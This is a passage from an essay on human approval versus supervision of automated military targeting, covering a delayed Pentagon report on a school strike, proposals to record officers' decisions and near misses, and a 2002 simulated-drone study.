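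Even the official report on a disaster can take a long time to appear. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to the defence secretary wanted to delay the report on the Minab school strike until after the elections at the earliest. The House defence bill would give the House Armed Services Committee the report within 30 days of its completion. Officials had said for months that the investigation was nearly complete, but the Pentagon still described it as ongoing, so the 30 days might not begin for some time.

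Marijan wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that independent reviewers can use. To help measure judgement, the record would have to include what the machine proposed, what the officer could see, how long she had to decide, and why she agreed or refused. Civil aviation shows that people will report near misses if it's safe. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and published them without the pilots' names. Publishing near misses is harder for armed forces, because the list would also show an enemy how to fool the weapon. The incident repository proposed in the Senate could keep the details secret and still publish totals.

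There is also little experimental evidence comparing approval with supervision. In a 2002 study, Heath Ruff and colleagues had people manage simulated drones and found that software that asked for consent had some advantages over software that acted unless they objected, but the task involved no political crisis. There appears to be no public trial in which trained crews used both arrangements while signals, orders and neutral ships changed around them.

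Records of vetoes can't replace such trials or planted errors, because they include only mistakes that somebody noticed. An officer who approves everything produces no vetoes and reports no near misses, so until one of her approvals ends in disaster, her record looks like that of an officer whose machine is never wrong.
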